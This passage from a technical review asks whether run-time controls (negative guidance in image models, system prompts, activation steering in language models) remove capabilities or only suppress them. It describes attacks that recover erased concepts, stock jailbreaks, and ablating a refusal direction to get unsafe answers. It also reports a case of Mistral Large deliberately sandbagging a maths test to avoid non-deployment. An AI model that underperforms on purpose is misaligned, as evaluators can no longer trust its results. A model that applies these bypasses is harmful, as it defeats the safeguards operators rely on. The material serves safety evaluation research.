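Guidance can also suppress concepts the operator did not block. When the operator blocked one of ten everyday objects and a prompt asked for it directly, TraSCE cut the rate at which a classifier recognised that object from 78.2% to 0.06%. It also cut recognition of the other nine objects from 78.2% to 55.8%. Negative prompting reduced their recognition almost as much, while UCE did not reduce it on average.

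Absolute rates vary widely between research groups. For Safe Latent Diffusion at its Max setting on P4D, Jain and colleagues report 35.8%, *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports 74.2%, and Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, report 78.8%. The last group used a higher detector confidence threshold for counting a success, which should if anything have lowered its figure.

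Choi and colleagues also found a much smaller advantage for TraSCE. In their main comparison it beat negative prompting on four prompt sets out of six and lost on the other two, including MMA-Diffusion, where it let through 49.0% against 45.3%. With a different sampler it came out ahead on all three sets they tried. Part of the disagreement may come from what the two groups call negative prompting. Choi and colleagues subtract λ(ε_np − ε_∅) from the prediction for the user's prompt, and the size of that push doesn't depend on δ. If the prediction already includes ordinary guidance and λ equals s, the result is

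ε_∅ + s(ε_p − ε_∅) − s(ε_np − ε_∅) = ε_∅ + s(ε_p − ε_np)

which is the rule that TraSCE starts from. Their baseline may therefore already have contained much of the improvement.

### Recovery with learned vectors

Searching for an input that brings the concept back while the control stays on is a harder test than replaying old prompts. In 2023, Pham and colleagues used versions of textual inversion to run this search against all seven erasure methods they knew of for Stable Diffusion. Their tester has access to the weights, knows which method is in use and has some computing power, but may not change the weights.

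The seven methods were negative prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion, ESD, UCE, Selective Amnesia, Ablating Concepts and Forget-Me-Not. Selective Amnesia trains the model to draw something else when asked for the concept, and Ablating Concepts overwrites the concept with a related one. Forget-Me-Not uses training to reduce the attention that the concept's name receives.

The object test covered ten classes, such as chain saws and golf balls, with 500 pictures for each. The celebrity test used Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. A classifier recognised 77.9% of the original model's objects and 90.9% of its celebrities. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage recognised with the method in place, then the percentage after recovery. The recovered fractions use the formula given earlier.

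| Method | Changes weights | Objects | Recovered fraction | People | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | No | 28.6 → 76.2 | 97% | 44.7 → 73.2 | 62% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | No | 23.0 → 79.5 | 103% | 5.0 → 72.3 | 78% |
| ESD | Yes | 0.2 → 60.1 | 77% | 0.4 → 60.7 | 67% |
| UCE | Yes | 2.9 → 59.4 | 75% | 0.0 → 62.3 | 69% |
| Ablating Concepts | Yes | 0.04 → 45.5 | 58% | 1.9 → 76.6 | 84% |
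| Forget-Me-Not | Yes | 3.9 → 44.6 | 55% | 0.3 → 47.0 | 52% |
| Selective Amnesia | Yes | 10.6 → 40.3 | 44% | 4.8 → 67.1 | 72% |

Attacks almost completely defeated the two run-time controls on objects. Even without an attack, these controls let objects through more often than the other methods did. With "French horn" as the negative prompt, a plain request for a French horn still produced a recognisable one 62.4% of the time.

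The lower fractions for the other five methods do not necessarily show partial removal. In the results for people, negative prompting had the second-lowest fraction, although its weights hold everything the original model's do. The searches also differed. For the two run-time controls, Pham and colleagues looked for a vector whose guided prediction matched the one the original model would make for the concept. For the other methods, they used ordinary textual inversion, which learns only from example pictures. A lower fraction could therefore mean that something is missing from the weights or that the search was weaker.

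Artistic styles came back too. Fifty participants rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that a picture shared the style of some reference works. The average rating across the seven methods was 1.31 before recovery and 3.7 after, which was higher than the rating for the original model's pictures.

For nudity, the detector counted about 100 exposed body parts in 4,703 pictures from the original model, 26 on average with a method in place, and 171 after recovery. The recovered fraction is 197%, but this is a poor measure of how much knowledge survived because the testers put the learned vector in front of every prompt, which made the request for nudity more direct than in the original prompts. A fair comparison would have used the same vector with the original model.

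Safe Latent Diffusion at Max was the hardest to bypass, probably in part because the search was computationally demanding. Each safety correction depends on earlier ones, so the testers had to approximate them. More memory made the approximation more accurate and improved their chance of success.

The form of the standard rule makes these results unsurprising. Solving it for the prompted prediction gives

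ε_p = ε_np + (ε̂ − ε_np)/s

so for any final prediction ε̂ there is some prompted prediction that leads to it. The rule shifts and stretches predictions without ruling any of them out. Whether an input exists that produces the required prediction at every step is a separate matter, and Pham and colleagues found inputs that came close enough.

However, their inputs were vectors, and a hosted service normally accepts only text. Someone who has the model weights, as their tester did, could turn off the negative prompt instead of searching for inputs that get past it. The text prompts from the fixed collections that got past the negative prompt are more direct evidence about hosted services.

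### Guidance that adapts at each step

Newer methods measure how strongly the unwanted concept is present as the picture forms and adjust the push to suit. The one from Choi and colleagues, Concept Removal Guidance, gets its measurement from predictions that the network can already make. Leaving out weights for the noise level, the presence score at one step is

‖ε_p − ε_∅‖² − ‖ε_p − ε_np‖²

The score is high when the prompt has moved the prediction far from the unprompted one and close to the concept's. In the one-dimensional example, the attacker's prompt scores 4.1² − 0.1² = 16.8, while an unrelated prompt with a prediction of −3 would score 9 − 49 = −40. The small gap between the prompt's prediction and the concept's, which makes standard negative prompting fail, therefore triggers the correction here.

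The method adds up these scores over the steps so far, giving extra weight to the current one as a forecast of the finished picture. If the total C stays at or below a threshold τ, the sampler leaves the prediction alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that brings the total down to τ:

ε̂ = ε_p − ω(ε_np − ε_∅), with ω = (C − τ)/(k‖ε_np − ε_∅‖²)

Here k is the weight on the forecast. In practice Choi and colleagues multiply ω by about 1.8 to push harder.

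Unlike a fixed push, this rule excludes some predictions, because no prompt can leave the estimated presence above τ after the correction. But the limit applies to an estimate, which assumes a perfectly trained model and depends on the words in the negative prompt. To get around the limit, an attacker needs an image that contains the concept but has a low estimated presence.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method cut the attack success rate compared with negative prompting, from 33.8% to 2.6% on P4D and from 45.3% to 16.4% on MMA-Diffusion. It also kept ordinary pictures closer to the original model's than any competing method did, and took 4.8 seconds per picture, compared with 3.2 for negative prompting. Tightening the threshold to zero lowered the MMA-Diffusion figure to 7.9%, but changed ordinary pictures about as much as plain negative prompting does. For violence, between 25% and 30%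 of attacks still worked.

Those results may somewhat overstate how well the defence works. Choi and colleagues chose their negative prompt's words by checking which terms scored highest on pictures made from P4D and MMA-Diffusion prompts, two of their test sets. When they used eight keywords suggested by a chatbot instead, the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion rose from 16.4% to 27.1%. They acknowledge that prompts adapted to the defence may still defeat it.

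*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a decision procedure to two existing run-time safeguards, Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE. SAFREE filters unsafe content out of the prompt's vectors before the network uses them. At each step, the procedure compares the direction of a possible correction with the direction toward the unsafe concept and with the direction that preserves the rest of the prompt. It then applies the full correction, applies a version with the harmful side effects partly removed, or leaves the original safeguard to act alone. The added correction fades during roughly the last quarter of the steps.

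On MMA-Diffusion, this cut the success rate from 88.1% to 16.9% for Safe Latent Diffusion and from 60.1% to 16.7% for SAFREE. The gains were smaller on a broader test of seven kinds of unsafe content, including self-harm and harassment. There, the average rate of inappropriate pictures fell from 17.0% to 13.1% for Safe Latent Diffusion and from 15.3% to 8.8% for SAFREE.

Five doctoral students also labelled all 1,000 MMA-Diffusion pictures for each version without knowing which method had produced them. They judged 15.3% unsafe for the improved Safe Latent Diffusion and 13.1% for the improved SAFREE, so most of the remaining successes are not detector errors. For an earlier add-on to Safe Latent Diffusion, they judged 44.1% unsafe, whereas NudeNet had flagged 29.7%. The absolute rates from automatic detectors can evidently be well off, by amounts that differ between defences.

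The adaptive methods make the concept harder to reach, but it is still reachable. At a success rate of 13.1%, someone drawing prompts at random from a public collection would need about eight tries on average to get an unsafe picture, while the unprotected model would usually need one. The extra tries could help a service that watches for repeated attempts. It is unknown how much the defences would slow a determined attacker, because both groups tested only published prompts and neither repeated the kind of search that Pham and colleagues ran with the defence switched on. New variants keep appearing, such as *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), which uses the geometry of the guidance to decide when to intervene.

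## Does a system prompt remove a capability from a language model?

A system prompt doesn't change a language model's weights, so it can't remove a capability. Negative guidance can't remove one from an image model for the same reason, but the two controls work differently. With negative guidance, a formula in the sampler pushes the image away from the unwanted concept at every step, whatever the user types. A system prompt is only text in the model's input, and its influence depends on how the model was trained to follow instructions.

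### How the model weighs the developer's text

Markers in the text show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, but the attention mechanism processes both the same way. Training teaches the model to prioritize the system prompt by rewarding replies that follow it when the two conflict. This priority is a learned tendency that other text can outweigh. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models follow the intended order of priority, ranks the system prompt above the user's message and the user's message above tool output.

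### Unlearning by prompt

Researchers have tried to imitate unlearning using only the context. In *In-Context Unlearning*, Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023) used models fine-tuned on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. To make a model "forget" one review, they began the prompt with that review and the wrong label, added two to six other reviews with correct labels, and ended with the review they wanted classified. The wrong label lowers the model's confidence on the "forgotten" review, ideally to the level of a model that never trained on it. The correctly labelled reviews keep the model from overcorrecting.

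To check this, they simulated an attacker who uses the model's confidence on the deleted examples to guess whether it had trained on them. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so random guessing would have a 1% detection rate. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the attacker's detection rate fell from 2.41% to 1.83% for five deletions and from 2.47% to 1.40% for ten. Accuracy on other questions also fell, from 72.0% to 68.7% for five deletions and from 72.2% to 60.3% for ten. Across four datasets and four request sizes, the prompt hid the deleted examples better than gradient ascent in 14 of 16 comparisons.

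That looks like the formal goal of unlearning, since the outputs come close to those of a model trained without the data. But the prompt has to contain the examples it is supposed to delete. When Pawelczyk and colleagues substituted a random training example, or left the true label in place, the method worked much less well. The operator must therefore keep the "deleted" data and send it with each request, where someone might extract it. The method also hides the influence of only a few individual examples, which is a much smaller task than suppressing a skill or a body of knowledge.

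In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tried plain instructions on larger targets. One instruction told the model to answer as if it had never known about the *Harry Potter* books. GPT-4 then scored the answers to 300 questions for familiarity with the series. The instruction halved Llama-2-7B's score, but the model still scored higher than a version fine-tuned to unlearn the books for only 20 steps. Larger models followed the instruction better, and GPT-4 followed it best.

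The effect on other abilities varied by test. Llama-2-7B's scores did not fall on two general tests but fell ten points on a third. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test with four options per question, its score fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing. An instruction about *Harry Potter* is very unlikely to have removed common sense, so the extra text probably disrupted how the model handled that question format.

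For hazardous knowledge, they put this sentence before every question: "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 48.7% on WMDP-Bio and from 58.1% to 46.1% on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects. Guessing earns 25% on either test, so the model lost 39% of its above-chance accuracy on WMDP-Bio and 36% on MMLU. The instruction therefore suppressed hazardous knowledge only slightly more than general knowledge. RMU, an unlearning method that trains the weights, reached 31.2% on WMDP-Bio and kept 57.1% on MMLU. On TOFU, which tests knowledge of invented authors, a one-line instruction didn't change the answers at all. That model had memorised most of the answers word for word, which may explain why the instruction had no effect.

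More recent prompts do far better. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, have a language model write short refusal rules, one for each topic to be forgotten. When a question arrives, a separate program measures how close it is to those topics, and adds the few most relevant rules to the system prompt only if it is close enough. On Qwen3-14B this cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 79.6% to 28.9%, near chance, while MMLU slipped only from 74.7% to 73.3%. (The system refused 91% of the biology questions, so refusals must have counted as guesses for the score to be as high as 28.9%.)

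Much of the improvement seems to come from leaving the rules out when they don't apply. In a variant that decides whether to refuse in a separate call, removing the distance check and showing rules with every question raised refusals on MMLU from 3.1% to 27.4%. The earlier prefix also appeared with every question, which probably explains part of why it performed worse, though newer models also follow instructions better.

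The design of the system-prompt version shows that the knowledge survives. In a single reply, the model writes a verdict on whether a rule applies and a candidate answer produced as though there were no rules. If the verdict is yes, the program discards the answer and refuses. Pan and Wang describe the knowledge as still encoded in the weights, and count it as an advantage that an operator can revoke a rule by deleting it. Refusal rates on TOFU remained at 94% or higher under two stock jailbreaks, one asking the model to play an unrestricted character and one telling it to ignore its rules. That test used the variant with the separate decision, and neither attack was designed for this defence.

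Thaker and colleagues assumed a user who asks straightforward questions and didn't test hostile inputs. They warned that prompts may be especially open to jailbreaks because the data is still in the model.

### Long and conflicting conversations

A system prompt can also lose influence without any attack. Attention weights add up to one, so each new token can reduce the share that goes to the system prompt. If all tokens scored equally, a 50-token system prompt would receive 10% of the attention in a 500-token conversation and 1% in a 5,000-token one. Real scores are far from equal, and a model can learn to keep attending to its instructions, so this arithmetic explains only why dilution might happen.

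There is some evidence that a system prompt's effect weakens over a long conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews work by Li and colleagues (2024), who found that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation and suggested fading attention as a cause. The model was LLaMA-2-70B in conversation with itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), so the figure of eight rounds may not apply to current systems. Other studies in the review found that compliance declined across several architectures as conversations got longer, and that models eventually returned to their default responses. If only the system prompt is suppressing a behaviour, that behaviour reappears when the model returns to its defaults.

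The decline may not continue indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured drift in artificial rewriting tasks and in conversations with simulated users, and found that it levelled off. Reminding the model of its goal lowered the level at which drift settled. *DIAL* (2026) compared giving an instruction once with repeating it at each of ten turns. An instruction given once worked less well than a method that steers every token the model writes. When the instruction was repeated, combining it with steering worked best. These instructions were in the user's turns and asked the model to include something in its text, so the comparison is only a rough guide to prohibitions in a system prompt. Still, both results support repeating a safety instruction, which takes an operator little effort.

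Conflicting instructions test a system prompt more directly. *IH-Benchmark* contains 2,688 scenarios, covering 48 families of constraint, in which a lower-ranked instruction contradicts a higher-ranked one. Performance still varies among leading models and between the two kinds of conflict (user against system prompt, and tool output against user). *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) varies how forcefully each of the conflicting instructions is worded, and finds that this changes how easily a user can take over the task. A developer who tests a system prompt only against mild requests will therefore overestimate how well it holds up.

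### Models told to answer wrongly

The clearest evidence of which capabilities remain under an instruction comes from experiments on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. An evaluator tells a capable model to answer wrongly, then tries to restore its score while the instruction stays in place. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so the evaluator knows in advance that the capability is still there. The experiment can therefore show how the suppression works and how far to trust the recovery test.

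Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested Llama-3-8B on grade-school science questions, mostly with four options. The model got 94% right under an honest prompt and 4% under an instruction to answer incorrectly. Even without looking inside the model, we can tell from the 4% score that it was picking out the right answers and avoiding them, because a model that lacked the knowledge would guess and get about 25%.

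Their recovery test needs access to the model's activations while it runs. At each layer ℓ, they average the activations at the last token of the prompt, once under the honest prompt and once under the instruction to answer wrongly. The difference between the averages gives a direction, scaled to length one:

v_ℓ ∝ mean h_ℓ(honest) − mean h_ℓ(sandbagging)

They then run the model under the instruction and replace its position along that direction:

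h → h − (h·v)v + t*·v

The middle term removes the activations' component along v. The last term replaces it with t*, the honest reference, which is the average position along v when the model runs under the honest prompt. Ordinary activation steering adds a fixed amount, so the result depends on where the activations started, whereas this edit sets the component to t* regardless of its starting value. For suppression by prompt, t* was close to zero, so removing the component was enough.

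A search picks the layers to edit without using the correct answers. It adds one layer at a time, choosing whichever brings the model's answer probabilities closest to those of the honest run. The edit also writes the same number for every question, so it cannot encode the answers. This rules out the problem with soft tokens, which can themselves supply the output a tester is looking for.

Editing one to three layers recovered 85% to 102% of the lost accuracy in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions not used to fit the edit. A random direction of the same length recovered nothing, so the recovery didn't come from merely disturbing the model. The same edit did not harm a model running under the honest prompt. Using the right directions at randomly chosen layers recovered 58% to 64%, which suggests that the suppression is spread over many layers and that the search mainly finds the best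 places to interrupt it. Le and colleagues also stacked the directions from all the layers they examined (18 to 29, depending on the model) and found that only about four to seven were independent.

Results across five models were much less tidy. The "after the edit" column below follows from the other figures.

| Model | Honest prompt | Told to answer wrongly | After the edit | Recovered fraction | Layers edited |
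|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94% | 4% | 86% | 91% | 2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 64% | 22% | 32% | 24% | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98% | 92% | 96% | 67% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 90% | 86% | 90% | 100% | 1 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 32% | 18% | 24% | 43% | 3 |

The instruction barely lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so the perfect recovery for Qwen2.5-1.5B amounts to four answers on a 100-question test. TinyLlama scored close to chance even without the instruction. Only the other two models had both real ability and a large drop in score. The edit restored nearly all of the lost performance in one and about a quarter in the other.

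All of the knowledge was in Llama-2-7B's weights. The edit brought out only 24% of it, but the prompt hadn't removed the rest.

### Restoring answers with random noise

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) used a less targeted method, which adds random numbers to the model's weights. The tester must be able to alter the weights but doesn't need to read them. The random numbers start tiny and grow in a hundred steps, and the test is repeated with five different sets of them. This noise should only worsen the performance of a model that isn't sandbagging, but in one that is, it may disrupt the underperformance before it disrupts the knowledge.

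The researchers divided each model's best score with noise by its score without noise. For models under a normal prompt, the ratio never exceeded 1.15, even though taking the best of hundreds of attempts tends to raise it. For models told to answer wrongly, the ratio ranged from 1.18 to 10.3, and the increase was statistically significant for every model-benchmark pair they tested repeatedly.

The largest ratios are less impressive than they look because a tenfold rise is possible only from a starting score below 10%, and guessing alone would raise that to 25%. School maths problems with open answers are better evidence because guessing rarely works on them. Noise raised two prompted models' scores on these problems by about 80% and 86%, though with wide margins of error.

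Tice and colleagues also tested Mistral Large without telling it to do badly. During the task, the model found a note saying it would not be deployed if it scored above a threshold in maths. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems, and in its written reasoning it mentioned the need to stay under the threshold. Two of the versions with added noise solved all 30 and didn't mention the note in their reasoning. Random noise can't teach a model arithmetic, so the ability must already have been in the weights. The note had been enough to suppress it, even without the authority of a system prompt.

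### Prompts and trained locks suppress in different ways

Sandbagging research more often uses password-locked models, which developers fine-tune to answer well only when the prompt contains a secret word. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared ways of drawing hidden abilities out of such models and concluded that prompting and fine-tuning could work but activation steering failed.

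Le and colleagues dispute the part about steering. Their edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, about as much as fine-tuning did. They attribute the earlier failure to adding a vector to the activations instead of setting their position along a direction. In one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the activations were at −28 along that direction when the model was locked and at +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved them about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply. Deleting the component moves them only to zero, short of that threshold, and recovered 34% of the gap on average. An added vector of the wrong size would also fall short.

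Le and colleagues also ran the method on three of the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. The claim that steering fails is therefore too strong for multiple-choice questions. The evidence is less clear for writing code, where the edit recovered 92% to 105% in three models specialised for programming but only 39% in a general one. Le and colleagues had built those locks themselves, and the locks may have been easier to undo.

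Noise gives conflicting results on models locked by training. It worked on both models that Tice and colleagues tried, but recovered no more than 3% in any of the eleven models. This conflict doesn't affect the results for prompts, because all eleven were fine-tuned.

A system prompt and a trained lock can produce the same wrong answers through different internal mechanisms. Le and colleagues compared the directions for the two kinds of suppression in four models and found them nearly at right angles, with cosines of about 0.06 to 0.13. A cosine of 1 would mean the same direction, and random directions give about 0.03. An edit fitted to suppression by prompt recovered almost nothing from a trained lock, and an edit fitted to a trained lock worked only partly and unreliably on suppression by prompt. When an edit was used on the kind of suppression it was fitted to, recovery was 96% to 104%.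 Evaluators therefore learn little about how easily they could undo a control trained into the weights from how easily they can undo a system prompt.

Circuit breaking limits what such edits can do. It trains a model to scramble its own activations on unwanted inputs, so that its output is incoherent. When Le and colleagues applied it on top of a password lock, their edit recovered −11%, as the score fell slightly further. On a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, the edit seemed to recover 89% when they scored only the model's choice of letter, but it recovered 35% when they counted only coherent text. Yet in Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken model, the password still brought accuracy to within four points of the original model's, so here too the capability had survived even though the edit failed to recover it.

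### When the model drops the answer

In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to reply "forgot" whenever a question concerned a word that the prompt marked for forgetting. To find where in the computation this instruction took effect, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at earlier layers to show which token each layer would have produced. When "Paris" was marked and the question was where the Eiffel Tower is, the middle layers already yielded "Paris", and "forgot" overtook it only at the last layer.

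The models were specially trained to obey the marker, so this isn't quite a test of a system prompt. A plain system prompt with the same request never produced "forgot". Adding five worked examples made Llama-2-7B say "forgot" 90% of the time when it should, but it then answered only 25% of the questions it was supposed to keep answering.

The internal evidence is also weaker than Takashiro and colleagues' phrase "pretend to forget" implies. On average, the right answer ranked first in only a small share of the readings. For models in which they had trained only the last layer, this share averaged close to zero, which they took as a sign of more aggressive forgetting. But training the last layer leaves all the earlier layers unchanged, so those layers can't have lost any knowledge. A low share may only mean that the lens failed to detect the answer.

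A prompt's effect on the computation probably depends on which behaviour it specifies. To answer wrongly as reliably as Llama-3-8B did, a model has to work out the right answer first, and the instruction changes what it does with the result. A model that refuses as soon as it recognises the topic may never work out the answer to the question. In both cases the prompt selects one of the behaviours the weights can produce. The knowledge stays in the weights, where the model can still use it if a later request omits the instruction or includes something that outweighs it.

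## Does activation steering remove a capability?

In activation steering, the operator's program adds a vector to the model's activations. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it can only suppress a capability. Steering looks like a firmer control than a system prompt, because a user can word a request so that it outweighs the prompt, but no message can delete the vector. It is still unclear whether steering can suppress a body of knowledge without damaging the model's other abilities, and whether the suppression holds when the wording of a request changes.

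### Three ways to edit an activation

Most steering starts from r, the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Dividing r by its length gives v, the same direction with length one.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses two. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 6) and (6, 6), which average (5, 6). Two harmless requests produce (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The position of an activation h along v is hᵀv, which is 7.8 for the harmful average and 2.8 for the harmless one.

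The first operation adds a multiple of the direction:

h̃ = h + αv

The harmless activation (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6 onto v. Steering with α = 5 moves it to (6, 5), where its projection is 7.6, close to the harmful average. If the model refuses harmful requests, it will now probably refuse this harmless one too.

The second operation removes the direction:

h̃ = h − (hᵀv)v

The harmful activation (6, 6) has position 8.4 along v, so the edit subtracts 8.4v = (5.04, 6.72) and leaves (0.96, −0.72), whose position along v is zero. In Llama 2 7B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, the edit removes only the position along v and preserves the positions along the 4,095 directions at right angles to it.

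The third operation, clamping, needs a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Feature i has a direction d_i and a strength a_i, which is usually zero and never negative. Some features respond to recognisable topics, such as viruses. To clamp a feature, the operator sets a_i to a negative value −c whenever it is above zero. This changes the rebuilt activation by −(a_i + c)d_i, so clamping adds a vector only where the feature is active.

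### A switch for refusal

The best-known steering direction controls refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and several token positions. They kept the vector that best controlled refusal on separate examples.

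The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and position lowered the refusal rates and led the models to give unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be harmful.

Deleting one coordinate can't teach a model anything, so the models' answers after the edit came from abilities already in their weights, which refusal had been hiding. When an operator adds the refusal direction as a safety measure, the model's refusal also doesn't show whether it has the knowledge to answer. Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga with the direction added, but could list them without it. The unsafe answers also show little about expertise, because the classifiers scored them for harmfulness, not accuracy.

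Refusal doesn't depend entirely on one direction, either. When Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama-2 7B to remove the direction, the model complied with 79.9% of a second set of harmful requests without its default system prompt, but only 22.6% with it. *Minionese* (2026) reviews later work suggesting that refusal is more complicated still. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

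Question format also matters. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examines this on WMDP, the set of hazardous-knowledge questions that includes WMDP-Bio. If requiring a letter answer suppresses refusal, a multiple-choice score can understate the effect of a control that works by making the model refuse.

### Why knowledge is harder to steer

Refusing is a disposition, a general tendency that can show up in a reply on any subject. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each reply showed the behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting scored 87.9. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, which takes biographical knowledge, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1.

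Those experiments tried to elicit knowledge, but suppressing it is probably difficult for the same reason. A single vector can capture a disposition because a disposition shifts many replies in a similar way. But a body of knowledge consists of many separate facts, and there is no obvious reason why steering along one direction would take a model from knowing them to not knowing them.

Finding such a direction is also hard. *MLLMEraser* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ideal contrast would be between a model that has forgotten the material and one that still has it. But steering is meant to avoid training a model to forget.

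*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether run-time steering can make a model unlearn hazardous knowledge. It used Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, which initially scored 54.4% and 55.7% on WMDP and 58.4% and 59.6% on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The researchers obtained v from a probe that separated true answers from false ones, then added or removed it at increasing strengths. The steering worked as intended on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Adding the direction raised scores and removing it lowered them. But the WMDP and MMLU scores either held steady or fell together, so no steering strength suppressed the hazardous knowledge while preserving general knowledge.

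A truthfulness direction has no obvious connection with virology or hacking, so this is a fairly weak test of steering against a topic. Dang and colleagues also trained a similar shift into Zephyr-7B's weights, but only for texts on the hazardous topics. WMDP fell to 28.2%, while MMLU fell only to 54.9%. A random vector worked about as well, so the selectivity seems to come from which inputs are shifted rather than from the direction of the shift.

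Even when steering changes an answer, the model's internal state may not resemble that of a model that would give the new answer unaided. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating English into Spanish. They compared each vector with the change in activations when ordinary examples in the prompt lead the model to do the same task. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. When scaled to the natural size, they had almost no effect. Shih and colleagues chose these two cases because steering worked strongly in them, so the ratios may be unusual. Still, a model steered into wrong answers may have a very different internal state from a model that lacks the knowledge to answer correctly.

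### Clamping a topic

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer features tied to particular subjects, which a truthfulness direction lacks. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, clamped biology features in two small Gemma models. The first, gemma-2b-it, answered 44.0% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly. To exclude lucky guesses, they tested only the 172 questions it got right in all 24 orderings of the four options.

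One feature responded to text about evolution, mutation and natural selection. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the unedited model assigned more than 99% probability to the right answer. Setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference. That probability began to fall only when the feature was set to about −10, and near −20 the model assigned more than 99% probability to a single wrong answer.

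Deleting the feature did not hurt performance, as it should have if the feature held the knowledge. The clamp worked only at values far outside the feature's normal range, which ran from zero to about 11 in the test text. A model without the knowledge would also not be expected to favor one wrong option so strongly. The effect varied by feature and question, with a clamp causing errors in anywhere from 2 to all 24 orderings of the answer options. Guessing would cause about 18 errors.

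Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the steering direction mattered. They still used the biology features as detectors, but when one became active, they steered along a randomly chosen feature's direction instead. In gemma-2-2b-it, this suppressed much less knowledge and did more damage elsewhere. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked as well as the biology features' own directions, so the clamp may work in that model just by detecting biology and then disrupting the computation.

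Farrell and colleagues found that clamping 10 to 20 features in gemma-2-2b-it lowered WMDP-Bio scores about as much as RMU, which trains the weights. Clamping lowered scores on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but it impaired the prediction of ordinary web text less. They concluded that the original knowledge is "still contained in the weights".

A year later, Wang, Li and colleagues compared steering with RMU in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025). They tested both on WMDP-Cyber, the computer-security part of the collection. To steer gemma-2-2b-it, they added a fixed negative multiple of the direction of one feature that responds to cyber threats, rather than clamping the feature only where it was active. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

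| Version | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.59 | 56.83 | 49.20 | 43.75 |
| Steered, α = −200 | 29.94 | 35.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Steered, α = −500 | 27.13 | 25.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 27.13 | 56.00 | 47.12 | 39.80 |

Guessing scores 25%, so the drop from 37.59% to 29.94% means the weaker setting cut the model's above-chance accuracy on cyber questions by 61%. It cut above-chance accuracy on MMLU by 66%, so the steering damaged general knowledge slightly more than the knowledge it was meant to suppress. The zeros on the other two tests suggest that the model could hardly produce a usable answer.

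Wang and colleagues then kept the weaker steering on and reworded the cyber questions in four ways, such as setting them in a story or presenting them as hypothetical. Accuracy rose from 29.94% to between 33% and 42%, which recovered 40% to 158% of the accuracy that steering had removed on the original questions. A value above 100% suggests that some of the rewording made the questions easier, so the fair comparison would be with the unsteered model on the same reworded questions. Even so, a user with no access to the model's internals could get more correct answers by rewording the questions.

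### The price of stronger steering

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how strongly a model can be steered before its other abilities decline. Raj steered each of seven dispositions up and down in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which gives 56 cases. In each case, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the estimated loss on three general tests within a set limit, then tested the same strength on new questions.

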